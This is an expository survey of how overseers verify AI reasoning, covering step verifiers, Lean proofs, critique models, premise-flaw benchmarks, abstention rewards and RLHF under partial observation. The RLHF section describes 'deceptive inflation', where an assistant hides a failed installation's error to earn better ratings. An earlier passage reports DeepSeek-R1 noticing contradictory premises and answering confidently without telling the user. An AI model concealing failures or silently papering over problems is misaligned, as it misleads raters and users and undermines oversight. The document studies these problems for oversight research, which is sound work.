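Jeon and colleagues classified 500 runs of an agent called Search-R1 on each of three datasets. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the agent reasoned incorrectly from the right document in 7.0% of runs, from an irrelevant document in 38.4%, and from no evidence at all in 14.8%. Most of the bad reasoning was thus a joint failure, in which the agent lacked the evidence and made a claim anyway. Checking only the final answers would have missed much of this, since only 44.9% of the runs that ended with the correct answer were free of errors.

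GraphRail is much weaker at deciding which runs contain an error. On HotpotQA, its best version caught 96.0% of Search-R1's flawed runs, compared with 56.2% for GPT-4.1-mini acting as a judge. But only 58.1% of the runs GraphRail flagged were flawed, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. A program that flagged every run would have been right 54.8% of the time.

These figures imply that GraphRail flagged about 84% of the error-free runs and GPT-4.1-mini about 14%. Their sensitivities ($d'$) are roughly 0.8 and 1.2, so GraphRail flagged runs more readily but was worse at distinguishing good runs from bad ones. Jeon and colleagues rank the systems mainly by $F_6$, which weights catching errors far more heavily than avoiding false alarms. GraphRail scored 94.3 on it, but flagging every run would have scored 97.8.

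Its diagnoses may be more useful as advice. Search-R1's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 38.8% to about 46% when it received them during its runs. Another agent, ReAct, improved on one dataset but got worse on the other two. Jeon and colleagues think ReAct's rigid format made the feedback harder to use.

Makers of step verifiers can also adjust this balance directly. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered a verifier's internal activity just before it assessed each step. Shifting that activity in one direction made the verifier catch more errors but reject more correct solutions, and shifting it in the other direction did the reverse. The verifier was therefore leaning towards a verdict before it wrote its reasons. Engineers should be cautious about treating a reason such as "this was never established" as a diagnosis.

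### Where an error begins

A mistake in a model's reasoning may not be apparent until several steps later. A model working on a medical case might settle too early on a diagnosis that fits the first symptoms. The next few steps make sense if that diagnosis is right, and the problem shows only when a later conclusion conflicts with the facts of the case. A verifier that compares each step only with earlier ones could mark that conclusion as the first mistake.

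*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRO, a method meant to trace such errors to their origin. PRO checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it properly supports the next one. If a step passes only the check against earlier steps, PRO divides that part of the solution into smaller steps and checks again. It then lists up to five suspect steps, rewrites each one and checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. Finally, a language model uses these results to choose the most likely origin.

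The researchers compared PRO with GoV, a method that checks steps only against what came before. In a test on 400 grade-school math solutions using Qwen2.5-72B, PRO located the first error in 76.8% of the flawed solutions, compared with 71.0% for GoV. With three other models, PRO's gain was between zero and two points. PRO helped more in longer chains of reasoning. On an arithmetic task with adjustable length, it scored slightly below GoV on the shortest problems (98.4 versus 99.4) but well above it on the longest (56.5 versus 46.6).

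Medical reasoning was harder. Depending on the model, PRO found the origin of 27–42% of errors and GoV found 12–34%. PRO also rejected more correct reasoning. With Qwen2.5-32B, it accepted 71.1% of correct cases, compared with 81.8% for GoV. A verifier that looks at later steps has more chances to find the origin of an error, but also to wrongly flag a sound step.

PRO shows where in the reasoning a problem arises but not why. An early diagnosis may have been careless or the best conclusion from the symptoms known at the time. PRO uses later steps to judge earlier ones, which suits an engineer who wants to know where to intervene. To decide whether the model reasoned badly at that point, the engineer has to apply GraphRail's rule and consider only the evidence the model had by then.

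### What a formal proof leaves open

In mathematics, a formal proof checker can determine whether the steps of a proof follow. In Lean, the checker used for the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a person or model writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, assumptions and earlier theorems, so persuasive wording has no effect on the result.

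Lean also makes missing premises visible. Without the length of a sprint, nobody can prove in Lean that James runs 540 metres. A user can prove that he runs $9d$ metres for any length $d$, or add the assumption $d = 60$, which then appears in the theorem. A keyword lets authors leave part of a proof unfinished, but Lean warns them when they use it. A separate command lists the axioms a theorem depends on.

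The kernel does not check whether the assumptions are true, so it would still accept the theorems that assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis if that hypothesis were false. Contradictory assumptions are even more dangerous, because every statement follows from them and the kernel can then accept a proof of any theorem.

The formal theorem may also differ from the one its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, $2 - 3$ equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning under these conventions. A model asked to prove a difficult theorem might even succeed because a mistake in the formal version made it easy.

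A reader can let Lean check the proof but still has to check the statement, definitions and assumptions. For a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this means confirming that the formal definitions of 3-SAT, an algorithm and its running time match what complexity theorists mean by those terms.

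## What critique models allege

Lean can check a proof only after someone has written it in a formal language, and most answers come in ordinary language. A critique of such an answer names a fault that the overseer can check, whereas a numerical score doesn't show the overseer where to look.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes a simple case in which a model had to find values that satisfy a 3-SAT formula. A critique of a wrong answer was one clause that the values failed to satisfy, which an overseer can check in seconds. In an example from the paper's main task, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the setting was a video game, which a reader could confirm from the story.

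When writers made summaries deliberately misleading, people who saw critiques also found the intended flaw 50% more often than people who did not. But the models seemed to detect some flaws that they could not describe, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. The researchers also made the models criticise every answer, even a perfect one, so they needed separate scores to decide which critiques to use.

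### Bugs that are not there

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so that raters could check critiques against a known fault. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

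CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments, the edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints and still caught about as many real bugs.

The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT alleged a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique judged the answer seriously faulty in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critiques were useful, but about three-quarters of these allegations did not reveal a serious fault.

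### Naming the right fault

A critic can reject a bad solution for the wrong reason. Recognising this requires a record of what is actually wrong, which FindTheFlaws provides. Recchia and colleagues collected different annotations for different subjects:

- For science questions, experts revised deceptive solutions and recorded the step where the first error occurs. The researchers did the same for problems that apply mathematical and scientific theorems.
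- For medical questions, clinicians described what was wrong with GPT-4's arguments, taking a median of 29 minutes per question.
- For programming, two programmers per problem quoted and explained the faulty parts of arguments about whether a program works.
- For law, surgery and Lojban, at least two experts reviewed every sentence of a model's argument.

The critic first has to say whether the work is correct, then identify the fault. Another model decides whether the fault matches the expert's description. In the 2026 version, Recchia and colleagues report these results, using $F_1$ for correct work as the first measure:

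| Material | $F_1$, best model | $F_1$, experts | Fault named, best model | Fault named, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Science | 0.80 | – | 69% | – |
| Theorem problems | 0.87 | – | 87% | – |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | – | – | 40% | 26% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
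| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The best models match or beat the experts on most of these tasks, although the medical comparison is with a single clinician. Models and experts both did worst on arguments that reach the right verdict for bad reasons, like the one about the ducks. Experts often disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments, so a low score may partly reflect unclear labels.

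Recchia and colleagues (2025) conclude that recognising a flawed solution and naming its flaw are distinct abilities. On their science questions, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same $F_1$ (between 0.69 and 0.70), but GPT-4o named the first error in only 41% of flawed solutions, compared with 62% for o3-mini and 65% for Claude.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of measure, because GPT-4o also missed more of the flawed solutions. It flagged 75% of them, while o3-mini flagged 96% and Claude 92%. Assuming the models named no errors in the solutions they accepted, GPT-4o named the right error in about 55% of the flawed solutions it flagged, compared with 65% for o3-mini and 71% for Claude.

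The $F_1$ scores were equal because o3-mini and Claude called 45% and 42% of the correct solutions flawed, compared with 34% for GPT-4o. Critique models therefore still often invented faults on hard science questions in 2025, although the best $F_1$ has since risen from 0.70 to 0.80.

The labels in FindTheFlaws do not separate false premises from bad steps. In law, surgery and Lojban, a sentence counts as flawed if at least two experts found it illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong. The false premise "Alder is in Belgium" would get the same label as the bad step "Alder is in France, so Mira was not born in France". The experts also wrote explanations, which a researcher could use to sort the errors by cause.

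The researchers also excluded many questions that may have been flawed. They dropped 97 of the 319 medical questions because neither clinician had reached the official answer, and 18 Lojban questions because one reviewer considered both options wrong. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the benchmark hardly tests whether a critic can recognize that a question has no settled answer.

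### Three claims and the witness each one needs

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) require the critic to state what kind of fault it has found. They want to compare models on math problems that people can no longer fully grade. One model writes a question and answers it, and the other models can challenge both. If the question survives, a second model answers it, and the first model accepts that answer or criticises it.

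Each criticism needs a *witness*, which is evidence that someone can check without assessing the whole answer. The table applies the three kinds of claim to variations on the Acme case:

| Claim | Witness | Acme example | If the judges uphold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness: the answer contains an error | A counterexample, failed test or contradiction | The model answers "refuted", and the critic cites the passage that places Alder in France | The critic wins |
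| Ill-posedness: the question is ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete | Two incompatible readings, conflicting conditions or an undefined term | Acme had two founders, and only one was born in France | The question is void |
| Obscurity: a reader cannot check the answer with reasonable effort | A specific gap, such as an unexplained step | The model answers "supported, because Mira was born in Alder", and the critic points out that it never says where Alder is | The critic wins |

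After a short debate between the critic and the answering model, models not involved in the dispute vote on the claim. If the vote is unanimous, the verdict stands. Otherwise, people decide. "Upheld" means the critic has identified a real and substantial fault. "Rejected" means it has not, and the answering model wins. "Unresolved" means the people could not decide either, so the result does not count.

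A critic can lose even when the answer it criticizes is wrong. If it calls a proof circular when the real problem is a missing case, the judges should reject the claim, so that the critic doesn't win for being right by accident.

The three claims do not correspond neatly to the two causes of error. The judges would uphold the incorrectness claim in the Acme example whether the model had misread the third passage or had never seen it. Ill-posedness comes closest to an evidence gap in mathematics, where the question is supposed to supply every premise. The Acme question still has a definite answer if the search misses the third passage, so it isn't ill-posed.

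An obscurity claim is about what the answer shows its reader. In the example, "supported" is correct, and the model may well have had all three passages. Marro and colleagues write that a verified witness shows an answer is incorrect. This cannot be true of obscurity, where an upheld claim shows only that the answer left out something its reader needed.

### How often the judges upheld them

Eight models each had to write a question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. In 81 of the 352 cases, the model failed to produce a usable question in up to five attempts. The questions from the other 271 cases received 1,819 answers, of which the critics accepted 1,201 and claimed to find faults in 618. The judging models unanimously upheld 566 of these claims and rejected 10, and people decided nearly all the rest. The final tally of wins implies that about 593 of the 618 claims, or 96%, were upheld.

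That figure combines claims of incorrectness with claims of obscurity, so it doesn't show how often critics made each claim or how each one fared. The 81 failures likewise combine ill-posed questions with questions that their writers answered incorrectly. In the main experiment, people had to rule on only one claim that a question was ill-posed.

The judges were unanimous on about 93% of the claims about answers, and replacing the people with any one of the eight models barely changed the rankings. This agreement is weaker evidence of accurate judging than it seems, because a judge that upheld every claim would have been right about 96% of the time. In one case, an answer had confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator, and the answering model admitted the mistake. GPT-3.5 still voted for the answering model, although its written explanation called the critique valid, which is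 the same kind of slip as in the Labor Day verdict.

Marro and colleagues also compared the critics with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which agreed with 88–96% of their critiques. GPT-5.4 judged that the eight models had each answered between 16% and 99% of the questions correctly. It rated only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers as correct but agreed with 95% of its critiques. The researchers conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

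The published $F_1$ scores are almost exactly what the formula gives if the comparison includes no cases where a critic correctly accepted an answer. The agreement rates therefore probably show how often the alleged faults were real, but not how many faults the critics missed. GPT-5.4 found that the two answers contradicted each other in 160 of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, so the critics missed at least one wrong answer in each of those 160 pairs.

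Critics also look more reliable when many of the answers are wrong. Suppose a critic flags 90% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. If a third of the answers are wrong, as in this experiment, about 96% of its allegations will be sound. If only 3% are wrong, which is typical of the strongest models here, the figure falls to 58%:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.03}{0.9 \times 0.03 + 0.02 \times 0.97} \approx 0.58.$$

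A critic that behaved the same way would then raise false alarms in about 40% of its critiques. The 96% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often critics will invent faults in the best models' work.

### Objecting to the question

In Marro and colleagues' protocol, a model is invited to look for faults. Users rarely ask for this, so Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested whether models object without being asked. They used GPT-4.1 to plant flaws in 1,200 math problems, ranging from grade-school exercises to competition problems. There were 300 problems with each kind of flaw:

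- a statement that directly contradicts another, such as giving the share of German books in a library as both 10% and 20%
- a statement that contradicts what follows from several others
- a wrong step in a partial solution that the model has to complete
- a wrong step in a full solution, followed by a question about something else

Although the benchmark is about premises, only the first two kinds of flaw create contradictory premises. The other two test whether a model notices someone else's mistake in a solution.

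Each model received the flawed problem once as it stood and once with an instruction to check the premises and report any errors. Another model judged whether the response identified the flaw. These are the results for six of the 15 models:

| Model | Objected unprompted | Objected when asked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
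| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

Direct contradictions were the easiest to catch, and DeepSeek-V3 objected to more than 55% of them unprompted. Wrong steps in partial solutions were the hardest to catch. Models also objected less often on harder problems, with DeepSeek-V3's rate falling from about 48% on the easiest to 29% on the hardest.

Some models identified a flaw in a problem but did not mention it in their answers. One problem says that Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but also that she used 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 went over the contradiction repeatedly in its reasoning, then chose 182 and gave a confident total without telling the user that the premises conflicted. Fan and colleagues found the same behaviour in problems with missing premises.

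The benchmark never pairs the instruction to check with a sound problem, so the right-hand column gives hit rates without false-alarm rates. A model that invents a flaw whenever asked for one might also score well. This is a serious omission because the critics in FindTheFlaws rejected many correct science solutions.

Some planted flaws also make no difference to the answer. In one problem, Sarah spends $300 on books at $15 each and divides them equally among four children, but an added sentence says the amounts are in euros. Each child gets five books in either currency, so the added sentence creates no evidence gap. Li and colleagues counted DeepSeek-V3's answer of five as a failure because it did not mention the contradiction.

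The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. The more recent training experiments by Gu and colleagues and by Tong and colleagues suggest that developers can teach models to act on missing premises, but those experiments did not use this benchmark.

### When the critic is the one missing something

A critic with an overseer-side gap lacks evidence that the answering model had, and may mistake that gap for a fault in the answer. In the Acme case, a critic that has only the first two passages may allege that nothing places Alder in France, although the answering model correctly relied on the third passage.

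The protocol can correct this mistake if the answer quotes the third passage. Marro and colleagues give the judges a similar example, in which a critic says that a proof never established continuity and the answering model points to the line that established it. The judges should reject the critic's claim. But if the answer relies on the passage without quoting it, the critic has found an omission. The judges should then uphold a claim of obscurity, and the answer loses even though it is correct and well reasoned.

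None of the critique experiments above tests this directly. The math questions were meant to be self-contained, so the critic normally had the same information as the answering model. McAleese and colleagues gave CriticGPT short pieces of code and no access to other files. In a larger project, a critic with the same restriction could report that a function does not exist when another file defines it.

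The best evidence for the objection is the news-summary test by Kumar and colleagues, in which showing the judge the article removed many but not all of its false alarms.

Missing information can also keep a critic from finding real faults. Recchia and colleagues gave o3 the correct solution along with the flawed one to estimate how well a critic could do on the science questions in FindTheFlaws. With both solutions, o3 named the first error in 78.5% of cases, while the best score without the correct solution was 69.1%. The correct solution also supplies some of the reasoning, so the improvement does not come only from extra facts.

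The objection is therefore strongest when the answering model can search documents or read files that the critic cannot see. In those cases, "I found no support for this" should prompt a request for the evidence before anyone rules on the answer. In their rules, Marro and colleagues instead tell the judges that if the answering model supplies a missing justification during the debate, they should treat this as confirmation that the critic was right.

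That rule is reasonable for a test of complete proofs, where leaving out a step is a fault. In the Acme case, the same rule would count as a failure an answer for which the model only needed to show its source. If the model produced the third passage, that would establish that the answer is correct. To rule out a lucky guess, the overseer would also have to apply GraphRail's rule and check that the model had retrieved the passage before it answered.

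## What reward models teach when the cause is misjudged

Developers also use overseers' verdicts as training rewards, whether they come from a reward model, the judge of a debate or a program that checks final answers. An overseer that misjudges the cause of an error therefore affects how the model behaves on later questions.

### Four cases under an outcome-only reward

The simplest reward is 1 for the right final answer and 0 for anything else. In the Acme case, where the right verdict is "supported", it has these effects:

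| Inputs | Inference | What the model does | Reward | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Good | Reads all three passages and answers "supported" | 1 | Sound reasoning |
| Adequate | Bad | Takes Alder for a person and answers "refuted" | 0 | Avoiding the mistake |
| Inadequate | Good | Lacks the third passage and answers "not enough information" | 0 | Abstaining less |
| Inadequate | Bad | Lacks the third passage and answers "supported" because Alder sounds French | 1 | Guessing |

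When the model has all three passages, the reward mostly works as intended, except that it also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Guo and colleagues found such reasoning in about half of the competition solutions they checked that had correct answers. When the third passage is missing, a lucky guess earns more reward than a justified abstention.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several answers to the same question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a model without the third passage is sampled eight times. It guesses "supported" three times and "refuted" three times, and abstains twice, so the average reward is 0.375. The lucky guesses score 0.625 above the average, while the wrong guesses and the abstentions all score 0.375 below it. Training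 therefore discourages abstaining as strongly as answering wrongly.

A valid argument from a false passage also earns no reward, like the correct multiplication with the misprinted sprint length. An occasional misprint may do little harm, because the same kind of reasoning earns the full reward on most other questions. The model is more likely to learn a bad habit from a gap that recurs throughout the training data.

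Instructions may not be enough to undo a habit of guessing. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they could abstain and that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that gets 10% wrong and the rest right averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains scores zero.

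### A price on wrong answers

One remedy is to make wrong answers cost more than abstentions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a rule with a confidence threshold $\tau$:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1-\tau & \text{for a right answer,} \\ -\tau & \text{for a wrong answer,} \\ 0 & \text{for abstaining.} \end{cases}$$

If the model has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is

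$$p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau.$$

Answering is therefore better than abstaining only when $p$ is greater than $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.85$, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. An answer with a 90% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, and one with a 50% chance scores −0.35.

This reverses the incentive when the Acme model lacks the third passage. A guess with a 50% chance of being right still earns 0.15 when it succeeds, but it loses reward on average, while abstaining does not. The rule doesn't help a model that reasons validly from a false passage. If that model is confident enough to answer, it now loses 0.85 instead of earning nothing.

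Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, show how sensitive models can be to the exact numbers. They paid 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward $r$ for abstaining. Under their rule, answering pays when the chance of being right is above $(1+r)/2$. They trained two small models on medical questions with four possible answers, plus the option "I don't know":

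| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right at which answering breaks even | Granite 2B: right | Granite 2B: abstained | Qwen 4B: right | Qwen 4B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

Before training, Granite answered about 47% of the questions correctly. If a model with that accuracy could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it should always answer when the break-even point is below 47% and never answer when it is above. Granite came close to this. Qwen was more selective. At the highest reward for abstaining, its wrong answers fell from 32.5% before training to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

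The rule gives a model a reason to estimate its own accuracy but doesn't teach it how. When Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions with their rule, the gains were inconclusive. They had more success with a separate selector, trained to predict whether each of the model's answers was right. On the TriviaQA dataset, a filter based on the original model's confidence let through answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector let through answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those were wrong. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector still scored worse than always abstaining.

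### The same price for different doubts

The threshold rule depends only on how likely the model is to be right. If a model that lacks the third Acme passage and a model struggling with a long proof each have a 50% chance of being right, the rule gives both the same reason to abstain. But the first needs another document, while the second needs more time or a better method.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on puzzles that included all the information needed to solve them. Each puzzle describes people who always tell the truth or always lie, and the solver works out who is who from their statements. A right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. This is the threshold rule on a different scale, with $\lambda = \tau/(1-\tau)$, so a threshold of 0.85 corresponds to a penalty of about 5.7.

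With no penalty, the model gave wrong answers to about 15% of the puzzles and almost never abstained. With penalties from 1 to 10, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 60–95% of the hard puzzles but only 5–15% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything. Since every puzzle had a definite solution, these models had learned to say "I don't know" when the reasoning was difficult, just as another model might when a document is missing.

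That ambiguity matters to whoever acts on the abstention. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the question each time the model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, because a fresh attempt sometimes found the solution. Asking the Acme model again would not supply the passage it was missing.

A reward can separate the two kinds of doubt if its designers know which questions lack evidence. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's awareness of its own limits from its ability to see that the given information does not settle a question. They wrote puzzles about the prices of dishes, in which each sentence relates two prices, and removed a necessary sentence from half of them. "Unknown" is the right answer only for the incomplete puzzles, so a model that finds a complete puzzle too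 hard gets no credit for giving up.

Learning to solve complete puzzles and recognise incomplete ones is difficult. Three small models solved almost none of the complete puzzles that needed more than six steps, and two of them were poor at recognising incomplete puzzles of any length. Training with GRPO also worked poorly, because the method compares a model's answers within a group. If every answer is wrong, none scores above average and the model learns nothing. The researchers therefore added a correct solution to each group, which made training more stable and improved the results.

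### Paying a model to name what is missing

An abstention is more useful if it identifies the missing evidence, and *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards models for doing this. One of its questions gives an equation for $x$ and asks for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. On such questions, a model earns 0.3 for answering "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing, which a second model checks by comparing the explanation with a reference. On questions that do have an answer, the right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns −1. Correct formatting earns an extra point in every case.

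The 0.7 for naming the missing fact makes abstaining the better choice at lower levels of doubt. Suppose the model would answer a complete question correctly 60% of the time, and let $u$ be the chance that the present question is incomplete. Answering then has an expected reward of $0.6(1-u)$. If the model's explanation would be wrong, abstaining has an expected reward of $0.3u - (1-u)$, which is higher only if $u$ is above 84%. If the model can name the missing fact, abstaining has an expected reward of $u - (1-u)$, which is higher once $u$ is above 62%.

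These rewards discourage the model from expressing doubt about hard reasoning. If a question is complete but difficult, a wrong answer carries no penalty and abstaining loses a point, so the model should always guess. The threshold rule creates the opposite incentive. These rewards suit a developer who wants abstentions to mean "something is missing", but not one who also wants protection from confident mistakes.

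Liang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters and tested which parts of the training mattered:

| Version | Right, complete questions | "I don't know", complete questions | "I don't know", incomplete questions | Missing information named, incomplete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
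| No incomplete questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No penalty for abstaining on complete questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No worked examples before reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |

Full training improved almost everything compared with the original model. Its drawbacks are clearer in a fairer comparison, with the version trained without incomplete questions. That version's accuracy on complete questions was 10 points higher, and it almost never abstained on them. The reward for explanations raised the share of gaps that the model named by about 5 points. The model's ability to name gaps came mostly from the worked examples. Without them, it usually abstained but seldom explained why.

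Tong and colleagues go further and use the ranking of responses from their missing-premise benchmark as a training reward. In the Acme case, their method, ACA-RL (Ask-Condition-Abstain Reinforcement Learning), would give these rewards:

| Response | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Which country is Alder in?" | 1.0 |
| Condition | "Supported if Alder is in France" | 0.6 |
| Abstain | "Not enough information" | 0.3 |
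| Assume openly | "Assuming Alder is in France, supported" | −0.3 |
| Invent silently | "Supported" | −1.0 |

Conditioning on a fact and assuming it use the same inference, but assuming it leads to a definite verdict that the evidence does not support. The reward therefore depends on what the model claims as well as how it reasoned.

Asking questions and giving conditional answers added less to the benchmark score than the rewards might suggest. Qwen3-8B scored only 3 points lower when the researchers trained it just to reply "I don't know" to incomplete questions. The same change lowered Qwen3-14B's score more, from 57.2 to 49.4. During training, abstentions appeared early, while questions and conditional answers became common only gradually.

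ACA-RL also preserved more of Qwen's ordinary ability than "I don't know" training did. Relative to training only on complete questions, ACA-RL lowered Qwen3-8B's score on grade-school math by 2.4 points, while "I don't know" training lowered it by 5.8. ACA-RL lowered the model's scores by less than a point on each of two harder math tests and by 2.3 points on university-level science problems. But for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ACA-RL lowered the grade-school math score more than "I don't know" training did (2.7 points compared with 0.9).

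The share of incomplete questions in the training data changes this balance. In shorter runs, raising the share from 10% to 50% increased the missing-premise score from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered grade-school accuracy from 92.5% to 82.1%. The usual share of 30% gave a score of 43.8 and an accuracy of 90.1%.

### Right decisions with incomplete grounds

These rewards still give full marks to any right answer on a complete question, whatever the reasoning behind it. This matters especially when a model applies rules to a case and people need to know the grounds for its decision. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two explanations correctly reject a claim. One says the applicant missed a deadline, although a valid waiver had removed that obstacle. The other accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim because it was never covered. An outcome-only reward would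 give both explanations the same score.

The benchmark covers government policies, contracts, administrative rules and basketball transactions. Zhao and colleagues assess the *warrant*, meaning the stated support that links rules and evidence to a decision. They check four layers:

- **Rule use:** each judgment relies on the rules that govern it.
- **Condition:** the answer gives every required judgment correctly, including "unresolved" where the facts leave a condition open.
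- **Evidence:** the supplied material supports those judgments.
- **Aggregation:** the answer combines all the conditions as the rules prescribe.

A fifth check covers the final decision. A language model extracts the claims from each answer without seeing the reference, and a program with fixed rules then compares those claims with the reference. The resulting labels matched the combined judgment of three experts on 87% of a sample.

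Zhao and colleagues collected 86,784 answers from six models. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had an incomplete warrant, and the share ranged from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst. Of these incomplete warrants, 35.9% failed in at least two layers, so a single label for the cause would miss part of the problem. Rule use contributed most to the failures, and aggregation contributed more than evidence.

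The 40.2% figure can include correct answers with valid reasoning, so it is not the share of correct answers that rest on bad reasoning. For example, if a claim was never covered, that alone is enough to reject it. An answer that says so and ignores the deadline may be valid, but the benchmark marks it incomplete if the reference requires a judgment on the deadline. Dropping the aggregation check reduced the figure only to 35.7%. Asking models to state every condition, rule and piece of evidence reduced it by at most 2 points on average, so the omissions are not simply a result of vague instructions.

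A reward for complete warrants needs an evaluator that can recognise them. Zhao and colleagues measure this ability with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen answer with a complete warrant higher than one with an incomplete warrant, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50%. Among correct answers, the best of 18 existing evaluators reached only 57.26%. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 55.99% on these answers, but 70.54% when the test also included wrong answers. Wrong answers always count as incomplete, so an evaluator can do well on the larger set by spotting wrong decisions.

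The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on their warrant labels. It reached 69.24%, compared with 58.87% for the same model trained on whether the final decision was right. Both versions received the reasoning as input, so the difference came from the labels.

Even the warrant-trained model, the better of the two, would miss most incomplete warrants in practice. At the researchers' chosen cut-off, it flagged 33.6% of the incomplete warrants and 15.8% of the complete ones. The outcome-trained model flagged 20.7% and 13.0%. These rates correspond to sensitivities ($d'$) of roughly 0.6 and 0.3. When each model chose the best of 16 answers to a question, 60.7% of the warrant-trained model's choices had a complete warrant, compared with 59.5% of the outcome-trained model's choices and 51.0% of answers on average. These experiments tested the reward model only on finished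 answers. A model trained to score well on it might learn to state every rule and condition without reasoning any better.

### When raters see only part of the work

Zhao and colleagues could compare each answer with a complete reference. But people who rate an AI assistant often see only its final message or a log, not the web pages it read or the programs it ran. Lang and colleagues analyse what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches when the rater has this overseer-side gap.

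In their model, $s$ is everything that happened and $G(s)$ is its true value to the rater, who sees only an observation $o$. The rater has a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about how likely each course of events is, and judges the work by its expected value:

$$V(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s).$$

Given two observations, the rater prefers the first with probability

$$P(o \succ o') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(V(o)-V(o'))}},$$

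where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. Ordinary RLHF assumes that these preferences reflect $G$. They actually reflect $V$, so training rewards work for how good it looks to the rater.

This can reward hiding a failure. Suppose a failed software installation is worth −1 if the error message is visible and −3 if the assistant hides it, and not attempting the installation is worth 0. A rater who sees an empty log cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If the rater thinks a hidden failure is 10% likely, the empty log looks worth $0.1 \times (-3) = -0.3$. The rater therefore prefers the hidden failure to the visible one, even though it is worse. The preference reverses only if the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than one-third likely.

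*Deceptive inflation* is Lang and colleagues' term for an assistant getting better ratings than the best possible behaviour would, by making the rater overestimate its work more. The rater reasons correctly from what is visible, so the overestimate is not an inference error.

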